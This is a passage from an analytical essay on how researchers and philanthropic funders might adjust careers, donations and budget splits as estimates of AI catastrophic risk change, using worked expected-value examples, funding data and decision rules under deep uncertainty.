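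Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, show that staying with a topic can hurt researchers when their field changes quickly. They followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, which took off after the neural network AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier systems in 2012. Researchers who kept to their old topics continued to publish more, but their work lost citation impact. Those with successful records or established teams adapted more slowly.

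Similarly, if employers replace simple scoring software with AI agents that interview candidates, some of the researcher's expertise will go out of date even if she stays. If staying also reduces her productivity by 20%, her ten-year threshold falls from 6.9% to 5.6%, because she loses less by moving.

Changing field has drawbacks even at the start of a career, when people have little reputation to lose. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 PhD applications to one American university. Among applicants with similar records, the average change of discipline was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. Students who had changed discipline also graduated more slowly, with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time. They published and were cited about as much as other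 students.

Having a referee who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. This effect wasn't statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on the two alternative measures. It suggests the researcher should find a collaborator in AI safety before she applies for jobs there.

Together, these studies make a permanent loss of 20% look reasonable for a move between neighbouring fields, but they don't establish it. They measure admissions, degrees and citations, not how much harm the research prevents.

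### When it pays to find out more

Someone who isn't sure about moving can investigate first. The value of information measures how much this is likely to improve the decision.

Take a graduate who hasn't entered either field yet and so has no switching costs. Her credence is 6%, but she expects that once she has studied the arguments properly she will settle on either 2% or 10%, with equal chance. If she chooses now, she should work on catastrophic risk, which is worth 8 × 0.06 = 0.48 lives a year. If she studies first, she will choose near-term work at 2% and catastrophic-risk work at 10%:

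0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

The information is worth 0.12 lives for every year that she goes on to work.

Another graduate might expect to settle on 15% or 25%. His two figures are further apart than hers, so in that sense he is less certain. But he would work on catastrophic risk in either case, so reading more forecasts wouldn't change his decision, and he should start applying for jobs.

Investigation also takes time. If the first graduate spends a whole year on it and achieves nothing else, she gives up 0.48 lives. With *T* years left, the investigation pays only if:

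0.6 × (*T* − 1) > 0.48 × *T*

This is true when *T* is more than five years. If she can learn the same thing in a month, it is worthwhile with as little as five months left.

The researcher has to include what she would lose by switching. At a risk estimate of 10% with ten years left, she saves 5.76 lives if she switches now and 5.52 if she switches after a year, so waiting loses 0.24 lives. If a major safety evaluation due in a year could only change her estimate to 8% or 12%, she would switch either way and would gain nothing by waiting for the results.

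If the results are equally likely to change her estimate to 4% or 16%, waiting looks better. She would stay where she is at 4% and move at 16%. Waiting saves 6.3 lives on average, compared with 5.76 if she moves now and never goes back.

But she could also move now and return if her estimate falls to 4%. If returning takes another year but restores her old productivity, this plan saves an average of 6.2 lives, almost as many as waiting. 80,000 Hours' argument that people can go back is therefore good, but only for someone whose old job will still exist. Few single events are informative enough to move an estimate from 10% to 4% or 16%, so most people who wait for the next report will learn too little to justify the delay.

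### Testing personal fit

The graduate may learn more from finding out whether she would be good at the work. *How to find the right career for you*, by 80,000 Hours, defines *personal fit* as how well someone can expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field. Personal fit multiplies the value of the job, so a person with a fit of 0.5 does half as much good as average.

Suppose the graduate's credence is fixed at 6%, and her fit for catastrophic-risk work is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.75. Her average fit is 1, so the work is still worth 0.48 lives a year if she chooses blindly. If she learns her fit first, she will do near-term work when it is 0.25, since catastrophic-risk work would then save only 0.12 lives. When it is 1.75, catastrophic-risk work saves 0.84:

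0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.62

The gain is 0.14 lives a year, slightly more than the 0.12 she would get from settling her credence.

A gap as wide as 0.25 to 1.75 isn't extreme. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leading figures in several fields in which the top 10% made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. On average, someone in the top tenth contributed about five times the overall mean, and someone in the bottom half less than a third of it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some of the difference is luck, which a person can't predict by testing their fit.

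80,000 Hours recommends a series of tests, starting with those that take the least time and effort. A person reads for a few hours, talks to people in the field, and then tries a short project. They consider an internship, a fellowship or further study only after that. To judge how well such tests work, 80,000 Hours cites a review of a century of research on how employers select staff, which gives the correlation between each test and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the test has no predictive value, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

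| Test of fit | Time needed | Most similar employer's test | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, courses and conversations | 20–200 hours | Job knowledge test | 0.40 |
| Job applications | 1–4 weeks | Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Side project | 1–4 weeks | Work sample | 0.33 |
| Fellowship or placement | 2–24 months | None | Unknown |

The matches in this table are loose because the correlations come from employers' tests, not from courses or projects in AI safety. They also cover only the first couple of years in a job. Still, they are better guides than instinct. An unstructured interview, in which the interviewer forms an impression, has a correlation of 0.19. Years of experience in the field have a correlation of 0.07, which is mildly encouraging for people who are new to it.

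Even the best of these tests is often wrong, which greatly reduces its value. With two equally likely outcomes, a correlation of 0.33 means that a test picks the right one about two times in three. Suppose the graduate does a side project with this accuracy. After a good result, her expected fit is 1.25 and catastrophic-risk work is worth 0.6 lives a year. After a bad one, her expected fit is 0.75 and that work is worth only 0.36, so she chooses near-term work, which is worth 0.4. The average is 0.5 lives a year, so the project improves her choice by 0.02 lives a year, compared with 0.14 for a test that is always right.

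Over ten years that comes to about 0.2 lives. She gives up about 0.04 by spending four weeks on a project, so the project is still worthwhile, but a year-long test with the same accuracy would mean giving up 0.48 and wouldn't be worth it. To be worthwhile, a long fellowship has to offer more than information about her fit. Many do, because fellows also learn skills, meet employers and produce useful work. Several short tests of different kinds may be better than one long one, as long as they don't all measure the same thing.

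If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and ten years are left, the researcher saves 5.76 lives by moving if her fit is average, and 4 by staying. She should move if her fit is above 4 / 5.76, or about 0.69 times the average. She can test her fit within a month, but not whether the chance of catastrophe is really 10%. She can spend her evenings that month on a small safety project, show it to several people who hire in the field, and ask whether they think she would do at least two thirds as well as their typical recruit. If the answers are encouraging, she can apply for safety jobs while keeping her current one.

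### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. 80,000 Hours described the shift as "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and accepted that other causes would get less attention.

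80,000 Hours makes exceptions to its advice to individuals for people who can't make a large change now, fit much better in another field, or doubt that anyone knows how to help. For everyone else, its *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* suggests that people over 30 should usually apply their existing skills straight away, people under 24 should usually build skills first, and those in between could do either. It suggests that anyone still unsure make a guess, try it for three to twelve months, and then think again.

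Todd explained the reasoning behind this in May 2026 on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He plans around three scenarios. In the first, AI automates AI research within a couple of years and leads to AGI by about 2030. In the second, this happens in the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls for decades. Some people argue that everyone should act as if the earliest date is right, because the world would be least prepared then and each person's work would matter most.

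Todd thinks this is wrong for many young people. A student who has just started university may not have graduated by 2029, but after ten years in government they might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much. Suppose the increase is tenfold and there is a 20% chance that the most important decisions will still lie ahead by then. A year of work then would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 years of work today. Todd's "optimal year" is the one that best combines the person's growing ability with the shrinking opportunity. Established people have less to gain from waiting, so they can concentrate on the early scenario.

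This helps with timing, but the researcher doesn't fit neatly into either group, because she is established in her own field and would be a beginner in parts of the new one. If her auditing skills transfer, she should use them now. If they don't, her position is closer to the student's, but she has fewer years to catch up.

Todd's arithmetic on retraining is also slightly too optimistic. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that spending a year becoming 20% more productive is worthwhile even for someone with a five-year horizon. If the person does no other work that year, they get 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work instead of 5, and they need a horizon of more than six years to come out ahead. The similar claim in 80,000 Hours' primer, about a 30% gain, does hold over five years.

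Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' announcement of its new strategy referred to "AGI by 2030". It now says "within the next decade", and a note explains that the organisation considers 2030–2035 more likely than any time before 2030. Ten months after that change, the AI Futures Project and several other forecasters moved their timelines sharply earlier.

In the comments on Todd's April 2025 essay *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?*, a reader asked about the complaint that 80,000 Hours too often changes recommendations on which people base their careers. Todd replied that the best opportunities change as the world does, and that 80,000 Hours had been too slow to recommend AI more strongly after ChatGPT appeared.

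Todd's own career gives him some reason to say so. In 2016 he wrote a short piece urging people to work on AI, but he kept building the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, partly because its members could move to another cause later. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he almost wishes he had followed his own advice, since people who did are now often in senior positions. However, the people who followed it and didn't succeed are harder to notice.

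Both sides of this dispute have a point, because they have different people in mind. Someone choosing a first job loses little by following the latest advice, but someone with 15 years in a field loses much more with each switch, and should ignore any change in the advice that leaves them inside their band. An organisation that advises both groups at once will probably seem to change its advice too slowly for newcomers and too often for experienced people.

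### Leaving most plans alone

A person who raises their estimate of AI risk usually doesn't need to change every plan. Americans have roughly a one-in-seven chance of dying of cancer, and they still save for retirement and have children. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance of reaching that year without one, so she still has reason to save for a pension. But her choice of work depends on how much good she can do, and doubling a small probability of catastrophe can change that a great deal.

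Apocalyptic moods spread easily, as they have among some people who worry about climate change, and they tempt people to take the first job that seems relevant. 80,000 Hours warns against doing so, because two years of excellent work on something else will, it says, probably create more opportunities than four years of mediocre work on AI.

Another argument for staying put is that detailed forecasts of the distant future have a bad record, so people should divide the probabilities they give by a large factor, perhaps five. The researcher's 10% would become 2%, and she would stay in her field. This may be a reason to lower her estimate, but it doesn't show that someone who still believes 10% should act as if nothing had changed. If she already allowed for surprises in reaching 10%, dividing by five counts them twice.

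People can also respond to a higher estimate of AI risk without changing jobs. Todd encourages those who can't switch jobs to donate to AI risk work, explain the issue to others, or build political support for slowing AI down. He finds it odd that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem donate to other causes. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that working on one cause and donating to another would make sense only if the value of money and the value of work differed to an extreme degree.

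The switching band shows that a difference too small to justify changing jobs can still justify redirecting donations. At a credence of 6%, a near-term researcher who works on discrimination and has ten years left should stay in her job, because she would lose more by retraining than she would gain from the move. She can redirect her donations without retraining, and if a dollar pays for the same amount of work in either field, it does 20% more good in catastrophic-risk work. She should therefore keep working on discrimination and donate to AI safety.

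## Dividing a funder's budget

A researcher who keeps her job and redirects her donations can give every dollar to whichever work does more good, but a foundation with $10 million a year will often do better to split its money. It might split the money because returns diminish, because it dislikes risk, or because it can't decide between worldviews. How it should respond to a change in the estimate of catastrophic risk depends on which of these reasons it has.

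### Why split at all?

The simplest reason for a foundation to split its budget between two areas is diminishing returns. It does the most good by moving money between them until the last dollar in each achieves the same amount. A donor with $1,000 can't use up the good projects in either area, so she doesn't have this reason to split her donation.

Investors split their savings to reduce variance, the spread of possible results. Suppose, for illustration, that a donation to near-term work would certainly save one life, and the same donation to catastrophic-risk work has a 1% chance of saving 200. The risky option saves two lives in expectation, and an even split saves 1.5. An investor might accept the lower average, because losing her savings would hurt her more than doubling them would help. But a donation benefits other people, and the 200th life saved matters as much as the first. Holden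 Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes this point in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), where he writes that a funder suffers nothing like bankruptcy when it fails to do any good. A small donor who cares only about expected good should therefore give everything to the better option.

Some donors dislike the thought of having achieved nothing. They can split their donations for that reason, but they would be giving up expected good to feel safer. Other donors are averse to terrible outcomes for the world, regardless of who causes or prevents them. For them, preventing a catastrophe works like insurance, so their risk aversion is a reason to give more to prevention rather than to spread their donations.

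A foundation may also be unsure which worldview is right, including how much future generations count and whether injustice matters apart from its effect on welfare. News about AI will not settle these questions. The foundation can give each worldview a share of the budget, using one of the aggregation methods in Rethink Priorities' model or a simpler rule.

### How far the split should move

The effect of diminishing returns can be worked out exactly. Call the spending on catastrophic-risk work *x* and the spending on near-term work *y*. One more dollar is then worth:

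catastrophic-risk work: *pA* / *x*^*η*

near-term work: *B* / *y*^*η*

*A* and *B* scale the value of each kind of work, and *η* (the Greek letter eta) measures how fast returns diminish. The best split makes these two values equal, which gives:

*x* / *y* = (*pA* / *B*)^(1/*η*)

Suppose an even split is best when *p* is 5%, so *pA* / *B* is 1. If *p* doubles to 10%, the ratio of *x* to *y* becomes 2^(1/*η*). The last column of the table is instead for a foundation that starts by giving 30% of its budget to catastrophic-risk work.

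| *η* | Fall in the value of the next dollar when spending doubles | New share, starting from 50% | New share, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 59% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 73% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 80% | 63% |

A change in estimated risk should move more money when returns diminish more slowly. If *η* is close to zero, a tiny change can shift the whole budget from one cause to the other, which is why a small donor or a researcher choosing one job faces an all-or-nothing choice. At *η* = 1, a foundation that raises the share of its budget spent on AI risk from 30% to 35% is responding as if its estimate of that risk had risen from 5% to about 6.3%.

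Nobody has measured *η* for either kind of work, but there are some guesses. Karnofsky's intuition was that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. If the total good done is proportional to spending raised to the power 1 − *η*, then *η* is about 0.7. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives a similar result from a model of AI safety funding, where ten times the starting money makes success 2.1 times as likely. But a tenth of the starting money makes success 0.29 times as likely, so returns in the model diminish more slowly when the field has less money.

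The two areas may also have different values of *η*. For example, Karnofsky saw little sign of diminishing returns in cash transfers to poor people. The short formula doesn't work when the values differ, but a foundation can still compare the best project it has turned down in each area and move money towards the better one.

### Allowing for other funders

The formula gives the best split of all the money in the two areas, including other funders' money. Suppose, for example, that other funders spend $150 million on catastrophic-risk work and $50 million on near-term work, and a foundation has $100 million to add. If it thinks each area should get $150 million in total, it should give all its money to near-term work. If its estimate of catastrophic risk then doubles and *η* = 1, the ideal totals become $200 million for catastrophic-risk work and $100 million for near-term work, so it should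 give $50 million to each.

Catastrophic-risk work's share of all funding rises by 17 percentage points, but its share of this foundation's funding rises by 50, because the foundation is making the whole adjustment alone. If the other funders respond to the same news by moving $50 million of their own money, the total reaches $200 million for catastrophic-risk work and $100 million for other work, and the foundation should leave its grants unchanged.

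Disagreement between funders can also prevent a change in estimated risk from changing how money is spent. Suppose two funders have $100 million each and nobody else funds the field. The first wants three quarters of the total to go to catastrophic-risk work, and the second wants one quarter. Each offsets the other by giving its whole budget to the work it thinks is underfunded, so the total is split evenly. If both double their estimates of the risk, the second funder now wants 40% to go to catastrophic-risk work. That is still less than the 50% it already receives, so neither funder changes its spending.

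Global health provides an example of a large swing. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, committed $175 million for 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell. It later increased that commitment to $1 billion, almost six times as much, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell had raised $307 million from other sources in 2024, according to *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). If those donors give the same amount in 2026, the increase will less than triple the total from all sources.

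### When everyone switches at once

Researchers have the same problem as funders, but they usually know less about one another's plans. Suppose near-term work and catastrophic-risk work are equally valuable and have 1,000 people each, and *η* is 1. Then everyone's estimate of catastrophic risk doubles. Each near-term researcher concludes that catastrophic-risk work is now twice as valuable as their own, which is well above the threshold for switching. If they all switch, catastrophic-risk work will have 2,000 people and near-term work will have none.

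Ignoring the losses from changing fields, only 333 of them should have moved. If each loses 20% of their productivity by moving, the right number is 250. Catastrophic-risk work then has the equivalent of 1,200 people and near-term work has 750, and the next person would do equal good in either:

0.8 × 2 / 1,200 = 1 / 750

By the calculation in the previous section, the researcher should move at 10%. That is right for one person, who barely changes either field by moving, but wrong as a rule for everyone who shares her estimate.

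People whose fit for the new field is best relative to their fit for the old one should move first. An engineer who tests hiring software for hidden flaws could probably test a model for dangerous behaviour with little retraining. A lawyer who is one of a handful of experts on discrimination in lending should probably stay, even if she would be good at AI policy, because she is much harder to replace where she is. Employers in AI safety will select for fit with their own field but have no reason to consider an applicant's fit for the old one, so applicants have to consider that themselves.

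Before moving into AI safety, a researcher can look for signs that too many people already have. If good safety jobs stay empty for months, the field still needs people, but if dozens of strong applicants compete for each one, she would add little. If people move gradually, later ones can also see how many moved before them. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a field with more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving is a funder trying to attract people, so it has an interest in saying this, but it also sees up close which projects can't hire.

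### Where the money is now

Funding for catastrophic-risk work has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant applicants and donors, gives rough figures for 11 funders, counting a somewhat wider set of Coefficient Giving's grants:

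| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff on AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| SFF, funded by Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| All 11 funders | about 550 | about 1,800 | about 110 |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The total also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Some of the money counted isn't purely for catastrophic risk, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people.

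The best-known philanthropic commitment on the near-term side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Ford and Mozilla. In October 2025 it pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. Coefficient Giving has a smaller programme on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts that programme's budget at $10–30 million.

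Universities, regulators, consumer groups and banks all pay for work on near-term harms without labelling it as AI philanthropy, so we can't conclude that catastrophic-risk work gets 15 times as much money. Headcounts have the same problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important AI risks, but there is no good near-term equivalent, because it is unclear whether to count a bank's fraud team or a labour inspector who looks into scheduling software.

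A small funder could become much more worried about AI in 2026 and have no more reason than before to give to AI safety, because spending on catastrophic-risk work has grown. If that spending has risen from $550 million to $1.8 billion and *η* is 1, the value of the next dollar has fallen by about 70%. Doubling *p*, the estimate of the risk, makes up for only part of that, and the next dollar is still worth 39% less than a year ago. With an *η* of 0.7 it is worth 13% less, and with an *η* of 0.5 it is worth 11% more.

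This calculation assumes that the supply of good projects stayed the same, but it probably grew. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that returns would diminish strongly if funders spent much more. Ten years later, his former organisation spends over $1 billion a year and reports many exciting proposals. A bigger field can use more money well, so estimates of how fast returns diminish go out of date.

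Funders are now limited more by staff time than by money. The funders in the bulletin have about one staff member for every $16 million they expect to give, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that as Coefficient Giving's timelines shortened, it put more effort into finding people to fill important gaps for which it had received no good applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient Giving had to close an open call for proposals to free up the time. A person with good judgement about AI safety projects may therefore do more good by helping to distribute this money than by adding to it.

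### How Open Philanthropy divided its money

Open Philanthropy adopted *worldview diversification*, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. Karnofsky's main argument for it is based on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good when spent on the best one and one unit when spent on any of the others. Splitting the budget evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. If spending ten times as much on the best worldview only doubles its results, giving it the whole budget does 10 units.

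He also argues from fairness. Suppose people with different values had to agree on how to use their money before learning which of them would be rich. They might well agree that whoever became rich should give some of their money to the others' causes, up to the point where returns diminish. Under the same assumptions as before, the rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved by their own values, and everyone else would gain a great deal.

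A funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in any of them when its views change. A foundation that had ignored AI until 2026 would have had nobody on staff to judge a $20 million AI proposal.

Karnofsky accepts that the argument from diminishing returns fails if one worldview's options are thousands of times better than the rest. It would therefore fail for someone who took Rethink Priorities' scores of around 10³⁰ at face value. Karnofsky thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable in value once he allowed for doubts about expected-value calculation itself. He also thought diversification made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year or less, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the others.

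Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the money into "buckets" for different worldviews, based partly on how much credence each deserves. As in Rethink Priorities' model, this limits how much a change in estimated AI risk can shift the budget. Suppose the $10 million foundation reserves half its budget for a worldview that supports only near-term work, and splits the other half evenly between near-term and catastrophic-risk work. If its estimate of the risk doubles and *η* is 1, the share of that second half going to catastrophic-risk work rises from 50% to 67%, but the share of the whole budget rises only from 25% to 33%.

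Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving instead tries to fund only projects that clear a common bar for the good done per dollar, and it wants that bar to match GiveWell's. In July 2026 it lowered the bar from about 2,000 to about 1,000, where 1,000 means a dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer grants as a form of worldview diversification, but his colleague Otis Reid thinks the comparison of returns already covers everything that matters.

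The comparison is rough even with a common bar. When Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. These were health and development grants, where the evidence is much better than it is for AI risk. A funder who is unsure whether *p* is 5% or 10% should expect errors at least as large in *A* and *B*.

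Coefficient Giving responded to its changed view of AI by spending more on almost everything. The leader of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives shorter timelines and an expected wave of new donors as two reasons for the increase in AI spending. It made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, and approved $10 million for a mathematician's new safety institute 12 days after their first conversation. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces funding that brings its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. A funder whose wealth is growing can respond to a higher risk without cutting its other grants, so the billion dollars for AI safety doesn't show how Coefficient Giving would choose if its budget were fixed.

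### Spending now or later

A funder also has to decide how much to save for future years, when it will know more and its investments may have grown. Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Distant dangers are hard to foresee, so work done decades early may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought that specific research could be less than a tenth as valuable if done early. Other work is worth more when done early, such as correcting a field's direction, training people, and recruiting people who will recruit others. Research that requires a long sequence of steps also needs to start early.

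When Ord was writing in 2014, experts' median date for human-level AI was around 2040 to 2050. For someone who now expects it within a few years, the danger is easier to foresee, and recruits have less time to complete their training and recruit others. Ord's reasoning, which then favoured building up the field, therefore favours more direct work in 2026.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds a reason to prepare for early arrival even if it is unlikely. Only people working today can help if AI comes soon, whereas many others will have time to help if it comes late. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Using median guesses from a few colleagues, he multiplied three ratios:

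0.22 (how likely early arrival is, compared with late) × 1.5 (how relevant today's work would be) × 10 (how much more work the late problem will receive) = 3.3

By this estimate, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, which assumed that work today attracts more work later, work on late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable. If early and late arrival are now equally likely and the other guesses still hold, work on early arrival is more valuable in both models, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But the guesses varied widely, and his colleagues' figures for the last ratio alone ran from 1.4 to 30.

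Cook and Corlouer turned the question into a spending schedule. In their model, one funder controls all the money for AI risk and each year spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers. The rest earns a return. Research and influence build up a stock of preparedness, and the more of it there is when AGI arrives, the better the chance that things go well. These are the average shares of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

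| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. If the median date for AGI is 2030, a funder should spend faster if safety is harder. If the date is later, harder safety means it should spend more slowly, because it needs to build up more money before it can make much difference. So someone who becomes more pessimistic because the technical problem looks harder, but still expects AGI in 2050, has a reason to save, while someone who becomes more pessimistic because AGI looks closer has a reason to spend.

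The inputs are the modellers' guesses from 2022, and some results look odd. One reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it very counterintuitive that the heaviest spending starts after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this discredited the model. The broad advice to spend faster is better supported, because it also held in a second model with a different structure.

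Large changes in timelines matter a lot in this framework. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated that a funder that went from being nearly certain of medium timelines to nearly certain of short ones would do 40% more good by changing its spending to match. The gain from the opposite change was 20%. Small changes in credence made relatively little difference to the best schedule, especially for a funder that began about equally confident in short and medium timelines.

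An economist's model of an AI company also supports early spending. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers when the company should move computing power from its customers to safety research. In the baseline case, doing so early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less worried starting estimate. The choice between taking the computing power from customers and taking it from research on more capable AI is the same under both estimates.

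The case for saving some money has also become stronger in one respect. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Mia Taylor, discusses why paying for AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems might do far more research per dollar than people can today. A funder would need to have money left at that point and recognise the moment early enough to spend it. Cook and Corlouer's model includes a warning period of this kind, which greatly improved the chance of success but also raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

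In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He thinks this uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is upon us, so waiting for it to be resolved means acting too late. He also suspects that people who work on AI risk already concentrate heavily on early arrival. He calculates that a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if the chance of transformative AI within five years is one in five. A foundation with several grants can fund both urgent projects and slow ones, such as training PhD students, and only a funder very sure of its timeline should drop either kind.

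Funders can have reasons other than higher AI risk to spend faster. Coefficient Giving says that thinking transformative AI is more likely is a reason to spend a fixed health budget faster, because safe AI could make the world so rich that poor countries need less aid later. Near-term funders can reason similarly about any problem that AI might eventually solve. Coefficient Giving also expects other donors to give much more in a few years, so it spends its own money now to keep total funding steadier and help charities grow in time to use the new money.

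That money may never arrive. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed, but many AI safety funders' fortunes depend on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because the money would also be less useful if AI had stalled. That may be true of catastrophic-risk work, but a crash wouldn't remove the hiring software and scam tools already in use. A foundation that pays for near-term work out of AI shares therefore has good reason to sell some of those shares early.

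## Choosing when no single probability can be defended

So far the researcher has put one number on the risk of catastrophe, first 5% and then 10%. Suppose a colleague asks why she didn't say 3% or 12%, and she has no good answer. She then faces *deep uncertainty*, where nobody can defend a single probability distribution or model. She can still rule out anything below 1%, because she thinks it would mean ignoring real warning signs, and anything above 15%, because she thinks it would mean assuming too much about machines that don't exist yet. But she can't choose between the figures in the middle.

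Philosophers call a belief like this an *imprecise credence* and represent it as a set of probabilities. They sometimes picture the set as a committee whose members each have a definite estimate. Someone with an imprecise credence then needs a rule for acting when the members disagree.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. Based on the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one face in six definitely has a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 the *Belief* in a star and the 4/6 its *Plausibility*. Similarly, someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe might have complete evidence, 10% of it for and 90% against. Someone else might reach the same estimate with 0.1% for, 0.9% against and no information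 about the other 99%. The plausibility of a catastrophe is then 10% for the first person and 99.1% for the second.

Lohn admits that different ways of combining experts' answers can give very different results. In one of his examples, one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of 4%, and another gives 32%. A plain range from 1% to 15% is cruder but easier to work with.

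### Four rules for one choice

In the illustrative example, a year of near-term work saves 0.4 lives whatever the risk is. A year of catastrophic-risk work saves 0.08 lives if the risk is 1% and 1.2 if it is 15%.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst result is best. The worst result is 0.4 for near-term work and 0.08 for catastrophic-risk work, so the researcher should choose near-term work. But the 0.08 result occurs when AI is fairly safe. If she considers the case that is worst for the world instead, the risk is 15%, and catastrophic-risk work saves more. Anyone who uses maximin has to decide whether to guard against wasted effort or against a terrible outcome.

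*Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest worst regret, where regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the researcher does near-term work and the right figure is 15%, her regret is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 lives. If she does catastrophic-risk work and the right figure is 1%, her regret is 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32 lives. By this rule, she should choose catastrophic-risk work.

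Under *maximality*, one option beats another only if it is better at every probability in the range. Catastrophic-risk work is better above 5% and near-term work is better below it, so she may choose either. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds this rule plausible, though not uniquely correct, partly because it doesn't produce a preference when the evidence supports none.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes *robust satisficing*, in which a person decides what result is good enough, then looks for the option that would produce it in the widest set of circumstances. If 0.3 lives a year is good enough, near-term work qualifies across the whole range of probabilities, while catastrophic-risk work qualifies only above 3.75%, or in 80% of the range. If the researcher wants at least 0.5 lives a year, near-term work never qualifies, and catastrophic-risk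 work qualifies above 6.25%.

### When new evidence changes the answer

Under these rules, raising her best guess from 5% to 10% doesn't change her choice if the range stays at 1% to 15%. Her choice changes only if the evidence moves one or both ends of the range, or if she changes her mind about what is good enough.

| Rule | 1–15% | 2–26% | 6–10% | 1–8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Near-term | Near-term | Catastrophic-risk | Near-term |
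| Minimax regret | Catastrophic-risk | Catastrophic-risk | Catastrophic-risk | Near-term |
| Maximality | Either | Either | Catastrophic-risk | Either |
| Robust satisficing (0.3 lives) | Near-term | Near-term | Either | Near-term |

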